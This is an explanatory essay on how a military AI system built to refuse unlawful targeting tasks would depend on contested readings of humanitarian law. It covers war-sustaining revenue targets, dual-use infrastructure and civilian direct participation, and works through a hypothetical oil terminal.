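# Whose reading of humanitarian law a military AI system should apply

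## The law of targeting and why no single authority settles its meaning

Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, is the part of international law that limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its best-known treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. The written rules on whom and what an armed force may attack form the core of the law of targeting, and most of them came later, in Additional Protocol I of 1977.

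Armed forces are bringing AI into the planning and conduct of attacks. One possible safeguard is a refusing system, a military AI system built to decline tasks that its rules mark as unlawful. Refusal is straightforward when the order is to shoot prisoners, which no government defends as lawful. It is much harder when the target is a power station or a refinery, because governments that profess the same law disagree about whether such an attack is lawful. For these cases the designers have to adopt a reading, meaning one authority's interpretation of a rule whose text allows more than one. Even a system that passes every doubtful case to an officer relies on that officer's reading.

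### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Lawyers call this the rule of distinction, and two later articles set out in more detail what it requires.

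Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". States and experts dispute how far this exception reaches. The article also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective.

Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. As Schmitt (2026) summarises it in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, infrastructure counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if attacking it would bring the attacker a definite military advantage. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use. The advantage must exist in the circumstances at the time, so an object's status can change. A railway bridge that supplies a division at the front may qualify in March but not in April, once the division has left and the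 army has no further plans for the line.

Proportionality applies once a target has passed that test. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who reasonably expected little harm does not break the rule if the harm turns out to be great, while one who expected excessive harm breaks it even if nobody dies. Losses the enemy has inflicted on the attacker's own people do not count in the comparison.

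Article 57 turns these prohibitions into a sequence of duties, known as precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect excessive harm.

Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. Software could stop a task at the point where each of these duties applies, but each duty contains a word, such as "feasible" or "excessive",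 that the software's designers would have to interpret.

### Which states the Protocol binds

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. A United Nations list from June 2024 includes China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom among the parties. It shows the United States and Israel as parties only to the separate Protocol III of 2005, and omits India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed Protocol I in December 1977 but never ratified it, while Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The United States did ratify the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, although Sky News wrongly described it as outside "the Geneva Convention" altogether, according to Full Fact's *Sky News corrects report about the US and the Geneva Conventions*.

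The American refusal dates from the Reagan administration. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2023) show that the Pentagon's objections prevailed. In a March 1986 memo, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that the treaty's key provision would change the law "in favor of terrorists and other irregulars". His objection was about who may fight, so American lawyers could still accept much of the Protocol's targeting law on another legal basis.

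That footing is customary law, which binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Custom is especially important in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, because none of the three states is party to the Protocol. An expert primer on that war from Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, concludes that the Protocol does not apply there but that its core targeting provisions generally reflect custom. Human Rights Watch (2026) takes the same view.

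Customary law has no official text. The closest equivalent is a database of 161 rules kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes humanitarian law and works in war zones. The database grew out of a study the ICRC published in 2005. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) matches the Protocol's articles to these rules. Proportionality, for example, corresponds to Rule 14 and precautions to Rules 15 to 19. But a state can agree that a customary rule of proportionality exists and still contest its exact content. The designers of a refusing system for American, Israeli or Indian forces must therefore establish which rules bind the state as well as what those rules mean, while a French or British team faces mainly the second question.

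### Why readings differ and why the differences last

Much of the disagreement begins with the wording. Terms such as "excessive", "feasible" and "definite" set a standard without fixing how it applies to each case. The Protocol contains no formula for converting civilian lives into units of military advantage.

States have tried to narrow some of these terms for themselves. On joining the Protocol, many declared how they understood it. Verdragenbank's *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Verdragen van Genève van 12 augustus 1949*, the Protocol's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces these declarations. Canada takes "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. Belgium's declaration also includes both humanitarian and military considerations. Algeria's refers to the circumstances and to the information and means available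 at the time, but does not mention military considerations.

The declarations on "military advantage" differ in a way that could change the result of a proportionality check. Australia, Belgium and Canada all measure the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from its separate parts. Australia adds that the term covers a variety of considerations, including the security of the attacking forces. Suppose a high-altitude bombing run protects the aircrew but puts more civilians at risk than a low approach. On Australia's understanding, the crew's safety counts towards the advantage weighed against civilian harm. Canada's declaration does not mention the security of attacking forces, so it neither adopts nor rejects Australia's view. Engineers working only from the published declarations would know to count crew safety in a proportionality check for Australia, but would have no guidance on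 whether to count it for Canada.

Military manuals, in which armed forces set out the law for their own personnel, add to the differences in interpretation. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* treats some war-sustaining objects, which support an enemy's war effort indirectly, mainly by earning revenue, as military objectives. Few other states' manuals do the same.

Just Security's *Understanding the Fog of Law*, an account of an expert workshop that covered targeting law and AI among other fields, treats ambiguity as something that both hinders international law and helps it function. In targeting law, ambiguity probably helps because governments with opposed interests can all sign a treaty that forbids "excessive" harm, whereas few would sign one that set a number. Governments reached agreement in 1977 partly by leaving the hard cases open.

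In domestic law, a court would eventually close many of those gaps, but no court has general compulsory jurisdiction over targeting under humanitarian law. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, and its reach depends mainly on whether the accused's state or the state where the crime took place has joined it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined. In 2026 the US government announced a campaign to "systematically disable the ICC's ability to operate", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Vows Campaign to End ICC ‘Threat’ to Americans*. Article 90 of the Protocol provides for an international fact-finding commission, but the commission cannot give a binding ruling on what the law means. A state that accepts its competence in advance does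 so only towards other states that have done the same.

Few attacks come before a judge, and those that do are hard to judge. The court must assess what the commander expected based on the information available, which the attacking state usually holds and often keeps secret. Each state therefore interprets its own duties first, and its interpretation is usually final.

Diplomacy has not produced an authority to settle the law's meaning. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC appealed to states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) reports that states were due in Geneva in mid-November 2026 to deliberate on what could form the basis of an instrument. A broader effort seeks to renew respect for the existing law. The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced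 guidance from states in early November, and its *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026) called governments to a conference in Jordan on 7 December. Both the guidance and the conference aim to improve compliance with the law, and neither creates a body to rule on its meaning.

The rules of treaty interpretation still exclude many readings, because they require good faith and attention to a text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose. No competent lawyer argues that an army may bomb a school because its pupils are enemy nationals. The disputes concern cases between the plainly lawful and the plainly unlawful, which in modern air campaigns include attacks on fuel, electricity, transport and communications.

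### Who issues readings, and with what force

Several kinds of authority publish or apply readings of targeting law. They differ widely in whom they can bind.

| Source of the reading | Usual form | Formal force |
|---|---|---|
| States | Declarations on joining a treaty, military manuals, official statements about particular attacks | Can direct the state's own forces; does not bind other states, though it can serve as evidence of custom |
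| International courts | Judgments and advisory opinions | A judgment binds the parties to the case; an advisory opinion binds nobody, though later courts may follow it |
| National courts | Judgments | Bind within that state's legal system |
| The Red Cross (ICRC) | Commentaries on the treaties, the 2005 study of custom, guidance | Not binding; courts, scholars and many governments give it considerable weight |
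| Expert groups and scholars | Privately written manuals, joint statements, articles | Not binding; depends on the quality of the argument and the standing of its signatories |
| Military lawyers | Advice to commanders on plans and targets | Usually advisory; the commander decides and answers for the decision |

A government can order its soldiers to follow its reading of the law, but that doesn't make the reading correct, and other states are free to reject it. *Israel's Rewriting of the Law of War* (Rubenstein, 2023) disputes the Israeli government's statements on proportionality and civilian harm. After the strikes on Iran, a group of legal experts published a statement through Just Security that the attack had clearly violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which is a separate body of law from targeting. No officer in either war had a duty to follow these critics, however good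 their arguments. A designer who encodes a state's manual gets a rule that already has authority over the people who will use the system, along with any errors in the manual. Encoding the Red Cross's reading instead would make the system somewhat independent of the state at war, but the designer would have to explain who gave an outside body the authority to stop a military order.

### Three forms of refusing system

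A refusing system acts on encoded rules, meaning legal or policy rules that people have put into its code, settings, training or instructions. It can take at least three forms, which differ in what happens when the system refuses.

A staff officer planning an attack might ask a language model to compare weapons, summarise the file on a proposed target or draft a strike plan. If the plan conflicts with an encoded rule, the model declines to draft it and can give a reason. The officer can then dispute the reason, consult a lawyer or write the plan without the model. The refusal delays the attack and may leave a record, but it does not physically prevent the attack.

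Targeting software works earlier and less visibly. It sorts through imagery, intercepted signals and databases to propose targets, or it filters a list people have drawn up. A refusal here may consist of leaving an object off the list or removing it. Unless the designers make the software report what it excluded and why, planners may never learn that a legal rule affected their choices.

The remaining form is a weapon that selects its own targets. Bruun and colleagues count a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can find a target, choose it and use force against it without further human involvement. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that states have not agreed on a definition. Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with target profiles people programmed beforehand, and refusing means holding fire.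 Its users may not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. Its reading of the law therefore has to be in place before launch, and there may be no one able to question that reading afterwards.

This last form has also produced disputes. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts think the "specific military objective" at which an attack must aim can be a class of targets, such as a type of tank, while others insist on one particular target. Boulanin and colleagues describe a deeper division over whether humanitarian law regulates only the effects of an attack or also requires human evaluation and judgement. On the first view, a military may use any mix of people and machines whose effects are lawful. On the second, some decisions must stay with people however well the machine performs.

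States broadly agree that the legal duties fall on humans, not machines. According to Bruun and colleagues, states also seem to accept that people may use autonomous functions to support, inform and carry out parts of the judgements the law requires, although they dispute how far this may go. A machine's refusal is therefore neither a court ruling nor legal advice, and a commander who attacks after the system has flagged no legal problem remains as responsible as before.

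### The oil terminal

A hypothetical oil terminal stands on the coast of an enemy state. It exports nine-tenths of its oil, and the state taxes those exports. The remaining tenth goes to army depots. The terminal also feeds a city's power station from a separate supply. Twelve civilians work there at night.

In a variant of the case, the army receives no oil. The terminal exports that tenth as well, and all the other facts stay the same.

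## When infrastructure and sources of revenue may be attacked

The oil terminal supplies an enemy army with fuel and an enemy treasury with taxes. Governments agree that supplying the fuel can make the terminal a lawful target, but they disagree about whether supplying the taxes can. In the variant, the army receives no oil, so what a refusing system should do depends on which view of the taxes it applies.

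### From fuel stores to tax revenue

Article 52(2) allows an attack on the terminal only if the terminal contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, a Just Security critique of a Justice Department opinion, says the US *Law of War Manual* adopts the article's definition word for word. American lawyers and their critics are therefore arguing over the same text.

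An object that passes the contribution test usually passes the advantage test, but not always. Suppose an army crosses a river by six bridges. Each contributes to its operations, yet destroying one may achieve nothing if traffic moves to the other five. Under *FM 6-27* (2019), the US Army and Marine Corps manual on the law of land warfare, a commander may consider the loss of one bridge as part of a plan to cut them all.

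Lawyers classify objects by how directly they contribute to military action. War-fighting objects, such as bases, weapons and the armed forces' fuel stores, have an immediate link to it. The link is less direct for war-supporting objects, of which an arms factory is the standard example. Just Security reports universal agreement that both kinds can be military objectives if attacking them offers a definite advantage.

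War-sustaining objects are even further removed from the fighting. The US naval handbook, quoted in Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear*, describes them as supporting an enemy's warfighting capability "indirectly, but effectively". Its examples include exports whose proceeds pay for arms. The United States devised this category, and none of the three labels appears in Article 52. The dispute is over whether the treaty's phrase "military action" covers such indirect support.

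### The American reading and its limits

Under section 5.6.6.2 of the *Law of War Manual*, an object need not offer immediate tactical gains or contribute to a specific military operation to be a military objective. *FM 6-27* explains that "military action" means the general prosecution of the war, so contributing to the enemy's war-sustaining capability is enough. Its list of objects that have often counted as military objectives includes facilities for refining, storing and distributing oil, but each one must still meet the definition.

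Section 5.17.2.3 of the *Law of War Manual* gives two examples. Union forces destroyed Confederate cotton during the American Civil War to deprive the South of money for its military operations, and coalition forces in Afghanistan destroyed narcotics to weaken the finances of the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

The destruction of cotton is a weaker precedent for attacking sources of revenue than it appears. Goodman (2017), in *The Obama Administration and Targeting “War-Sustaining” Objects in Noninternational Armed Conflict*, defends the American position but concedes that the arbitration claims over cotton concerned the confiscation and destruction of property, not the choice of military targets. The *Law of War Manual* itself places the cotton under the rules on seizing and destroying enemy property. According to *FM 6-27*, an army that may attack an object may also seize or destroy it by other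 means. The reverse does not follow, so a right to burn captured cotton does not establish a right to bomb cotton.

The drafting history contains evidence for both sides. As Goodman recounts, a Red Cross draft of 1972 referred to objects that contribute "effectively and directly" to the enemy's "military effort". The final text dropped "directly", and the negotiators also rejected "direct" and "immediate" as descriptions of the advantage before settling on "definite". These choices favour the American reading. But the final text also replaced "military effort" with "military action", which sounds closer to fighting. The rapporteur of the working group admitted that he was not very clear about why the group chose its wording.

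The fullest official account of the limits is *Applying the Law of Targeting to the Modern Battlefield* (O'Connor, 2016), by Jennifer O'Connor, then the Defense Department's general counsel. She denied that American forces could attack any source of revenue simply because of what it was. She argued that each additional link in the causal chain between an object and military action generally makes the advantage less certain, and so less likely to count as "definite". She also considered who controls the object. A small family business selling oil would not generally qualify as a target, because the enemy does not run it, and neither would a bank operated by civilians. Another consideration was whether the enemy could easily find the money elsewhere.

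Ryan Goodman, who had served as O'Connor's special counsel, turns the point about replacement into a stricter rule. In the wording quoted by Just Security, a revenue source may be attacked only if it is a "regular, indispensable, and principal source for directly maintaining military action". An engineer could turn these required conditions into a checklist more easily than O'Connor's considerations, which are factors for a lawyer to weigh, although someone would still have to decide when income is "indispensable".

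Neither version appears in Article 52. The discussion of military objectives in *FM 6-27*, issued three years after O'Connor's speech, rules out hypothetical or speculative advantages. It does not tell commanders to consider whether the enemy could replace the revenue. A system built from the manual alone would therefore apply a looser rule than one built from the speech.

### Why most experts reject it

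Groups of experts have considered the American reading several times and have almost always rejected it. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, which legal and naval specialists prepared between 1988 and 1994, was an early example. Harvard's manual on air and missile warfare and the Woomera Manual on military space operations also rejected it, as did a majority of the experts for each of the two editions of the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. Their reasons, as Just Security summarises them, are that revenue-earning objects are too far removed from military action and that accepting them as targets would erode the protection of civilians.

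A study group of the International Law Association, a worldwide body of international lawyers, gave the most developed reason. It said that exports that finance a war are too remote from military action, because an enemy could construe almost every civilian activity as indirectly sustaining the war effort. Even a bakery helps finance a war by paying taxes, so if that were enough to make something a lawful target, the principle of distinction would protect very little of a modern economy.

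O'Connor's and Goodman's limits respond to this objection, and they do exclude the bakery. They are harder to apply to a large industry, because they depend on predicting how an enemy government will spend its money. A state that loses its oil income may cut pensions and schools long before it cuts ammunition. The attack would then not weaken its army, and the attacker would have to foresee this from outside, in wartime.

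The Newport Manual on naval warfare was written by people who have served as legal advisers to the naval forces of Australia, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Just Security. The manual records that most states do not recognise a war-sustaining contribution as part of the definition of a military objective. But a Defense One article on the manual (2023), using oil tankers as its example, describes this as a disagreement that states may reasonably have. On that account, the American reading is a minority view but an acceptable one.

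Counting the manuals also overstates the number of separate judgements behind them, because some of the same scholars worked on several. Michael Schmitt, a long-standing critic of the American position, edited the first Tallinn Manual. The experts took part as individuals and could not commit their governments.

There is less evidence from governments. In 2008 NATO's American supreme commander argued that forces in Afghanistan could attack drug producers and assets that funded the insurgency. Just Security recounts that the German general commanding the alliance's joint force headquarters at Brunssum objected that this would violate international law, and the American general commanding in Afghanistan made the same objection. Their position prevailed, and NATO agreed instead to destroy drug assets linked to the insurgency in support of Afghan law enforcement. American officers therefore did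 not all share the American reading. The episode is weaker evidence of how the allies read the law, because Goodman finds it unclear whether some of their later objections were based on international law or on their own domestic law and policy.

The United States later acted on its own reading. In November 2017 its forces in Afghanistan began a campaign against Taliban revenue, and by April 2018 they had carried out 75 airstrikes on narcotics production sites, according to UN reporting reproduced by the ICRC. The ICRC's *Afghanistan, Strikes on Drug-Processing Facilities* describes a later operation in Bakwa district, after which the Afghan interior ministry announced that 68 Taliban drug laboratories had been destroyed and 150 Taliban members killed. The district governor said that 45 civilians had died, many of them laboratory workers. If the laboratories were civilian objects, the strikes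 were unlawful regardless of how many people died.

### The strikes on Islamic State oil

The strongest case for the American reading is the campaign against the oil trade of Islamic State, the armed group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. *Follow the Money* (Miller and Corey, 2017) explains the legal reasoning behind the campaign. Miller and Corey were US Army judge advocates, the uniformed lawyers who advise commanders. By their account, oil and gas brought in about half of the group's estimated $1 billion in revenue in 2015, and most of that income paid for military operations.

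The first strikes, in September 2014, hit small refineries that gave Islamic State fuel as well as money. They achieved little, because the group often repaired the damage within days or hours. In October 2015 the coalition began Operation Tidal Wave II, which aimed to disrupt the oil trade for months at a time and added tanker trucks to the targets.

Until then the coalition had left the trucks alone. They were civilian vehicles with civilian drivers, and the oil arguably became civilian property once a driver had bought it. The lawyers now concluded that the trucks had lost their protection because they were being used as the critical part of a network that mainly funded fighting. They treated the oil as a military objective even after its sale. As a fallback, they reasoned that if the oil was civilian property, its loss was incidental damage that would never be excessive. That "never"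 is hard to reconcile with O'Connor's insistence on judging each target by its own facts. The lawyers still considered the drivers civilians, and aircraft dropped leaflets to warn them away.

By December 2016 the coalition had destroyed more than 1,200 trucks. News outlets had reported that January that Islamic State was halving its fighters' pay, and in May a US Treasury official estimated that its oil revenue had fallen by half. The official attributed the fall partly to lower oil prices and action against smuggling. Later success cannot prove that an attack was lawful, because the test in Article 52 depends on the circumstances at the time. But these results show that an attack on revenue can weaken an armed force within months, which counts against the claim that the military advantage of such attacks is always speculative.

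On any reading, a refinery that fuels an armed group's vehicles may be attacked, and so may a truck taking that fuel to its fighters. The readings differ on whether a truck taking crude oil to a black market may be attacked. Miller and Corey therefore overstate the difference when they argue that the majority view would have ruled out the whole operation.

The practice of other states presents the same difficulty. O'Connor pointed out that Britain, France and Russia had also struck petroleum installations to deny Islamic State resources, and Miller and Corey suggest that the majority should reconsider its position. But a strike on an oil installation fits either reading if the enemy's forces use some of the oil. It clearly supports the American reading only when the attacking state gives lost revenue as its legal ground.

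Islamic State was also an unusually easy case under O'Connor's limits. It controlled the oil, passed the proceeds directly to its fighters and had no ready substitute. Most states have a central bank, can borrow, and collect taxes from many sources. The Taliban's drug income was a harder case. In a 2009 article that Goodman quotes, Schmitt called the causal link "especially attenuated" because the Taliban did not grow, process or smuggle the drugs but merely profited from those who did.

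Any rule the United States adopts also applies to attacks on its own side. Miller and Corey write that Americans would call an Islamic State attack on tanker trucks in the United States terrorism. They say the coalition's strikes differed because it took care to identify military objectives and spare civilians. Care in attack is a legal duty, but it does not change what a truck contributes to a war. An enemy state that took equal care could use the American reading to justify attacks on American oil. US prosecutors met a version of this problem when they charged Ahmed al-Darbi over an attack on a French oil tanker. The statute they used counts war-sustaining objects as military objectives, and Goodman sees a tension between that definition and the charge.

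### Objects that serve civilians and soldiers

A dual-use object serves both civilians and armed forces, as a power station or a bridge often does. The term describes the facts and has no legal effect of its own. Article 52 defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives, and *FM 6-27* states explicitly that no intermediate category exists. A power station that serves an air base and a whole city is a military objective if it passes both tests, even if the base uses only a small share of its power. The commander considers the civilian use afterwards, when assessing proportionality.

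Lawyers disagree about which civilian harm an attacker must count when striking a power station that has become a military objective. The station's own destruction is no longer damage to a civilian object, so on the narrowest view the attacker counts only harm to people and property nearby, such as a worker killed at the plant or a house hit by debris.

A wider view also counts the foreseeable results of losing electricity. If a hospital's generators will run out after two days and patients will then die, their deaths count as civilian deaths even though the bomb fell 20 kilometres away. The Red Cross holds that attackers must count indirect effects they can reasonably foresee. The American manual excludes mere inconvenience and temporary disruption to civilian life, so a short blackout that hurts nobody would not count against an attack.

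The widest view treats the loss of a civilian service as harm in itself. A city without power for a winter has suffered a serious loss even if investigators cannot link any deaths to the strike. This view takes account of what civilians suffer, but it is the hardest to reconcile with the text, which does not mention services.

The Yugoslavia tribunal faced a related problem over the Old Bridge in Mostar, which Bosnian Croat forces destroyed in November 1993. In 2013 the trial judges accepted that the bridge was a military objective because the opposing army used it, but they found its destruction disproportionate, largely because it isolated civilians who depended on the bridge for food and medicine. In 2017 a majority of the appeals chamber overturned the resulting conviction for wanton destruction, reasoning that destroying a military objective could not be wanton if doing so offered a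 definite advantage. The ruling concerned only that crime and did not settle the wider dispute over civilian function.

### Power stations before international judges

In May 2000, Ethiopian aircraft bombed Eritrea's nearly finished Hirgigo power station. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body the two states set up after their war, held in 2005 that the station was a lawful target. It considered power stations usually to be military objectives because a state at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. The exception was a station cut off from the general grid that supplies only humanitarian users, such as hospitals. Hirgigo qualified as a military objective even though it was unfinished, because Eritrea intended to use it and the word "purpose" in the definition of a military objective covers future use.

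The commission went further, writing in a passage quoted by Goodman that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". On that reasoning, the economic loss helped to justify the attack. Even the US manuals do not go as far in one respect, since *FM 6-27* says that lowering civilian morale and support for the war is not a definite military advantage. The commission did say that the losses must come from attacks on military objectives. But an object becomes a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite advantage, so using the economic loss to supply that advantage is circular. The commission's president, Hans van Houtte, dissented over Hirgigo.

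In March 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. In June they issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, who was defence minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed at civilian objects. They added that, for any installation that may have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

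This second finding bears on the dispute over civilian function. Few people are usually at a substation when a missile hits it, so the judges probably counted some of the effects of losing power. But the warrants rest on a low standard of proof and have not led to a trial, and the court has not published its full reasoning. The warrants also do not overrule Hirgigo. One could accept that power stations usually qualify as military objectives and still condemn a campaign that leaves millions without heating in winter.

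Oil has since become a target in the same war. During 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian refineries and the oil-exporting ports of Primorsk and Novorossiysk. President Volodymyr Zelensky described fires at Russian refineries, terminals and depots as the sanctions that worked fastest. The ordinary reading is enough to justify striking a refinery that supplies the Russian army. Striking an export terminal is harder to justify unless it also handles military fuel or serves the armed forces in another way. By comparing the strikes to sanctions, Zelensky described an attack on revenue, but he was making a political statement and gave no legal basis. Ukraine is a party to the Protocol, so if it formally argued that such strikes were lawful on revenue grounds, that would be far better evidence of a shift among states than another American manual.

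Political statements can also name whole classes of infrastructure. *Attacks on energy infrastructure should take risk of civilian casualties into account*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, reports that President Trump threatened energy infrastructure and bridges as tension over the Strait of Hormuz escalated. Under either reading, a whole class cannot be a target, and a planner would have to show what each bridge or power plant contributes and what its loss would achieve. The same would apply to a data centre that runs an army's logistics software alongside hospital records and bank accounts. The military software could make the building a military objective. How much the loss of the hospital records counts would then depend on how the dispute over civilian function is resolved.

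### Classifying the oil terminal

In the original case, the terminal sends a tenth of its oil to army depots. Article 52 sets no minimum share, and a tenth of a large terminal's output could keep many vehicles moving. Under both readings, the terminal would probably be a military objective. The attacker must still show a definite advantage, which would be hard if the depots were full and the army could get oil from another supplier.

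The two readings also differ on what counts as the attack's military advantage. Under the majority's reading, it is the army's loss of fuel. Under the American reading, it can also include the lost taxes on the other nine-tenths, so the attacker has more advantage to weigh against civilian harm. A planner following the majority's reading has more reason to check whether the army's tanks and pumps are separate from the export jetty, because if they are, they may be the only part that qualifies as a military objective.

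In the variant, the army receives nothing, so for most of the expert groups the terminal is a civilian object and an attack on it is unlawful. The mere possibility that the state could redirect oil to the army would not change this under *FM 6-27*. The manual extends "purpose" to possible future use, but it also bars attacks based on merely hypothetical considerations, and nothing in the case suggests that the state plans to redirect the oil. Following Hirgigo, if the city's power station is a military objective, the terminal arguably supports military action by fueling it. But this argument adds a causal link, and the facts do not show that the station serves any military user.

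The variant has no single answer under the American reading. Under the wording of the manuals, export revenue can be enough to make the terminal a lawful target. O'Connor's factors weigh against treating it as one, because the state taxes the oil trade, as the Taliban profited from drugs, and the money passes through a treasury before any of it reaches a soldier. Under Goodman's test, the attacker would have to show that the army depends on this terminal's taxes, and the facts of the case do not show this.

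| Reading | Original terminal | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Most expert groups | Military objective because of the army's fuel, if its loss offers a definite advantage | Civilian object |
| US manuals as worded | Military objective; fuel and revenue both count | Military objective if the lost revenue offers a definite advantage |
| O'Connor's factors | Military objective because of the fuel; revenue counts if its link to the fighting is close | Doubtful without evidence that the money reaches the army and is hard to replace |
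| Goodman's test | Military objective because of the fuel | Civilian object unless the army depends on this revenue |

The terminal also supplies the city's power station. This does not change these classifications, but it matters for proportionality if the attack also cuts the station's fuel. A planner who takes the narrowest view of civilian harm would count the twelve night workers but not the blackout, while one who takes a wider view would also consider how long the city could manage without power. A system that applies the expert groups' reading to the variant would refuse the attack without making either calculation, even if the workers had gone home and the city had fuel for a year.

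## When a civilian may be attacked

Separate legal rules apply to destroying the oil terminal and to targeting the twelve people who work there at night. Article 52 governs the tanks and pumps. Article 51 governs the workers, who keep their protection as civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. While a civilian is doing so, the enemy may target that person deliberately and need not count the death as civilian harm when judging proportionality.

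No treaty defines direct participation. The idea comes from Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protects people taking no "active" part in hostilities. Lawyers generally treat "active" and "direct" as synonyms. States outside Additional Protocol I, including the United States, accept the rule as customary law but disagree with other states about which conduct it covers.

### The Red Cross's definition

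The Red Cross made the most influential attempt at a definition in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which sets out ten recommendations. Nils Melzer, a Red Cross legal adviser, wrote them after five meetings, each with 40 to 50 experts. The guidance is not binding, and its foreword describes it as the view of the Red Cross alone. It treats an act as direct participation only if the act meets three conditions.

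The guidance calls the first condition the threshold of harm. Any likely harm to the enemy's military operations or capacity is enough, however small, so clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's telephones qualifies. An act with no military effect qualifies only if it is likely to cause death, injury or destruction, as when a sniper fires at civilians. Refusing to tell an army where its enemy is hiding does not qualify, because withholding help does not count as harm.

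The act must also cause the harm directly, which Melzer takes to mean in "one causal step". Financing an army or making its ammunition only builds up its capacity to do harm later. Whether the act was indispensable does not matter. Civilians who supply an army's food take only an indirect part, even though the army cannot fight without it. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Melzer relaxes the test for operations that need many people. A radio operator who relays orders during a drone strike harms nobody on his own, but he takes a direct part because his work is integral to a specific operation that causes harm.

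The remaining condition, belligerent nexus, is that the purpose of the act must be to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Refugees who fill a road may delay an army as much as people who deliberately blockade it, but only the blockaders take part in hostilities. A villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them looting his house is defending himself and keeps his protection. The condition depends on the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind, so even a child or a civilian acting under duress can lose protection.

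A civilian loses protection only during the act, which includes specific preparations and the journey there and back. A farmer who fights at night therefore regains protection each time he gets home, which lawyers call the revolving door.

Melzer treats the members of organised armed groups differently. A person with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves direct participation, is not a civilian while he holds that role, and the enemy may attack him even when he is asleep. The group's recruiters, financiers, propagandists and arms smugglers remain civilians unless they also fight. A refusing system that followed the guidance would therefore need evidence of what a person is doing at that moment or of his lasting role in a group, not just evidence that he supports the enemy.

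### The experts who withdrew

The Red Cross had hoped for a consensus document. Schmitt writes in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that a significant number of the experts, including him, asked the organisation to remove their names because they objected strongly to parts of the draft and didn't want readers to take their participation for support. Just Security puts the number at about a dozen. The Red Cross then published the guidance without naming any participants.

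W. Hays Parks, a former law-of-war adviser at the Pentagon, also withdrew. He and Schmitt published detailed critiques, as did Bill Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, and Kenneth Watkin, a former judge advocate general of the Canadian forces. Their objections concern causation, membership, time and restraint, and Melzer explains his reasoning on each in the guidance.

Schmitt says the experts agreed that the link between act and harm should be fairly direct, but that nobody at the meetings proposed limiting it to a single step. He gives the example of a civilian who reports troop movements to an intelligence centre. Analysts study the report and pass it to planners, who may watch the troops for some time before ordering an attack. Schmitt considers the civilian's participation obvious, even though several steps separate the report from the harm.

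Melzer favours a strict test because he thinks looser ones, such as "materially facilitating harm", would cover the entire war effort and remove protection from much of the population. His allowance for joint operations also covers many scouts, so he and Schmitt disagree mainly about help given before anyone has planned a particular attack. Schmitt suspects that the single-step requirement may be poor drafting, since the guidance's examples of indirect participation are mostly remote, such as scientific research and economic sanctions.

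Schmitt contrasts a cook in a state's army, whom the enemy may attack at any time, with a cook in an armed group, who is a civilian under the guidance even if everyone knows he belongs to the group. Watkin likewise argued that membership in an armed group should extend to people who do the support work that uniformed soldiers do in a regular army. Melzer compares the group's cook with a private contractor who feeds a state's army and is also a civilian. He adds that irregular groups rarely have enlistment papers or consistent uniforms, so a person's function is a safer guide to membership than loose affiliation or family ties.

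Schmitt replies that the law already presumes civilian status when there is doubt, so it does not need a further rule to protect people whose membership is certain. That is a good answer when an army has captured a reliable membership list. Under Schmitt's reading, targeting software could then propose attacking everyone on the list, while under Melzer's it would have to separate the fighters from the cooks and clerks.

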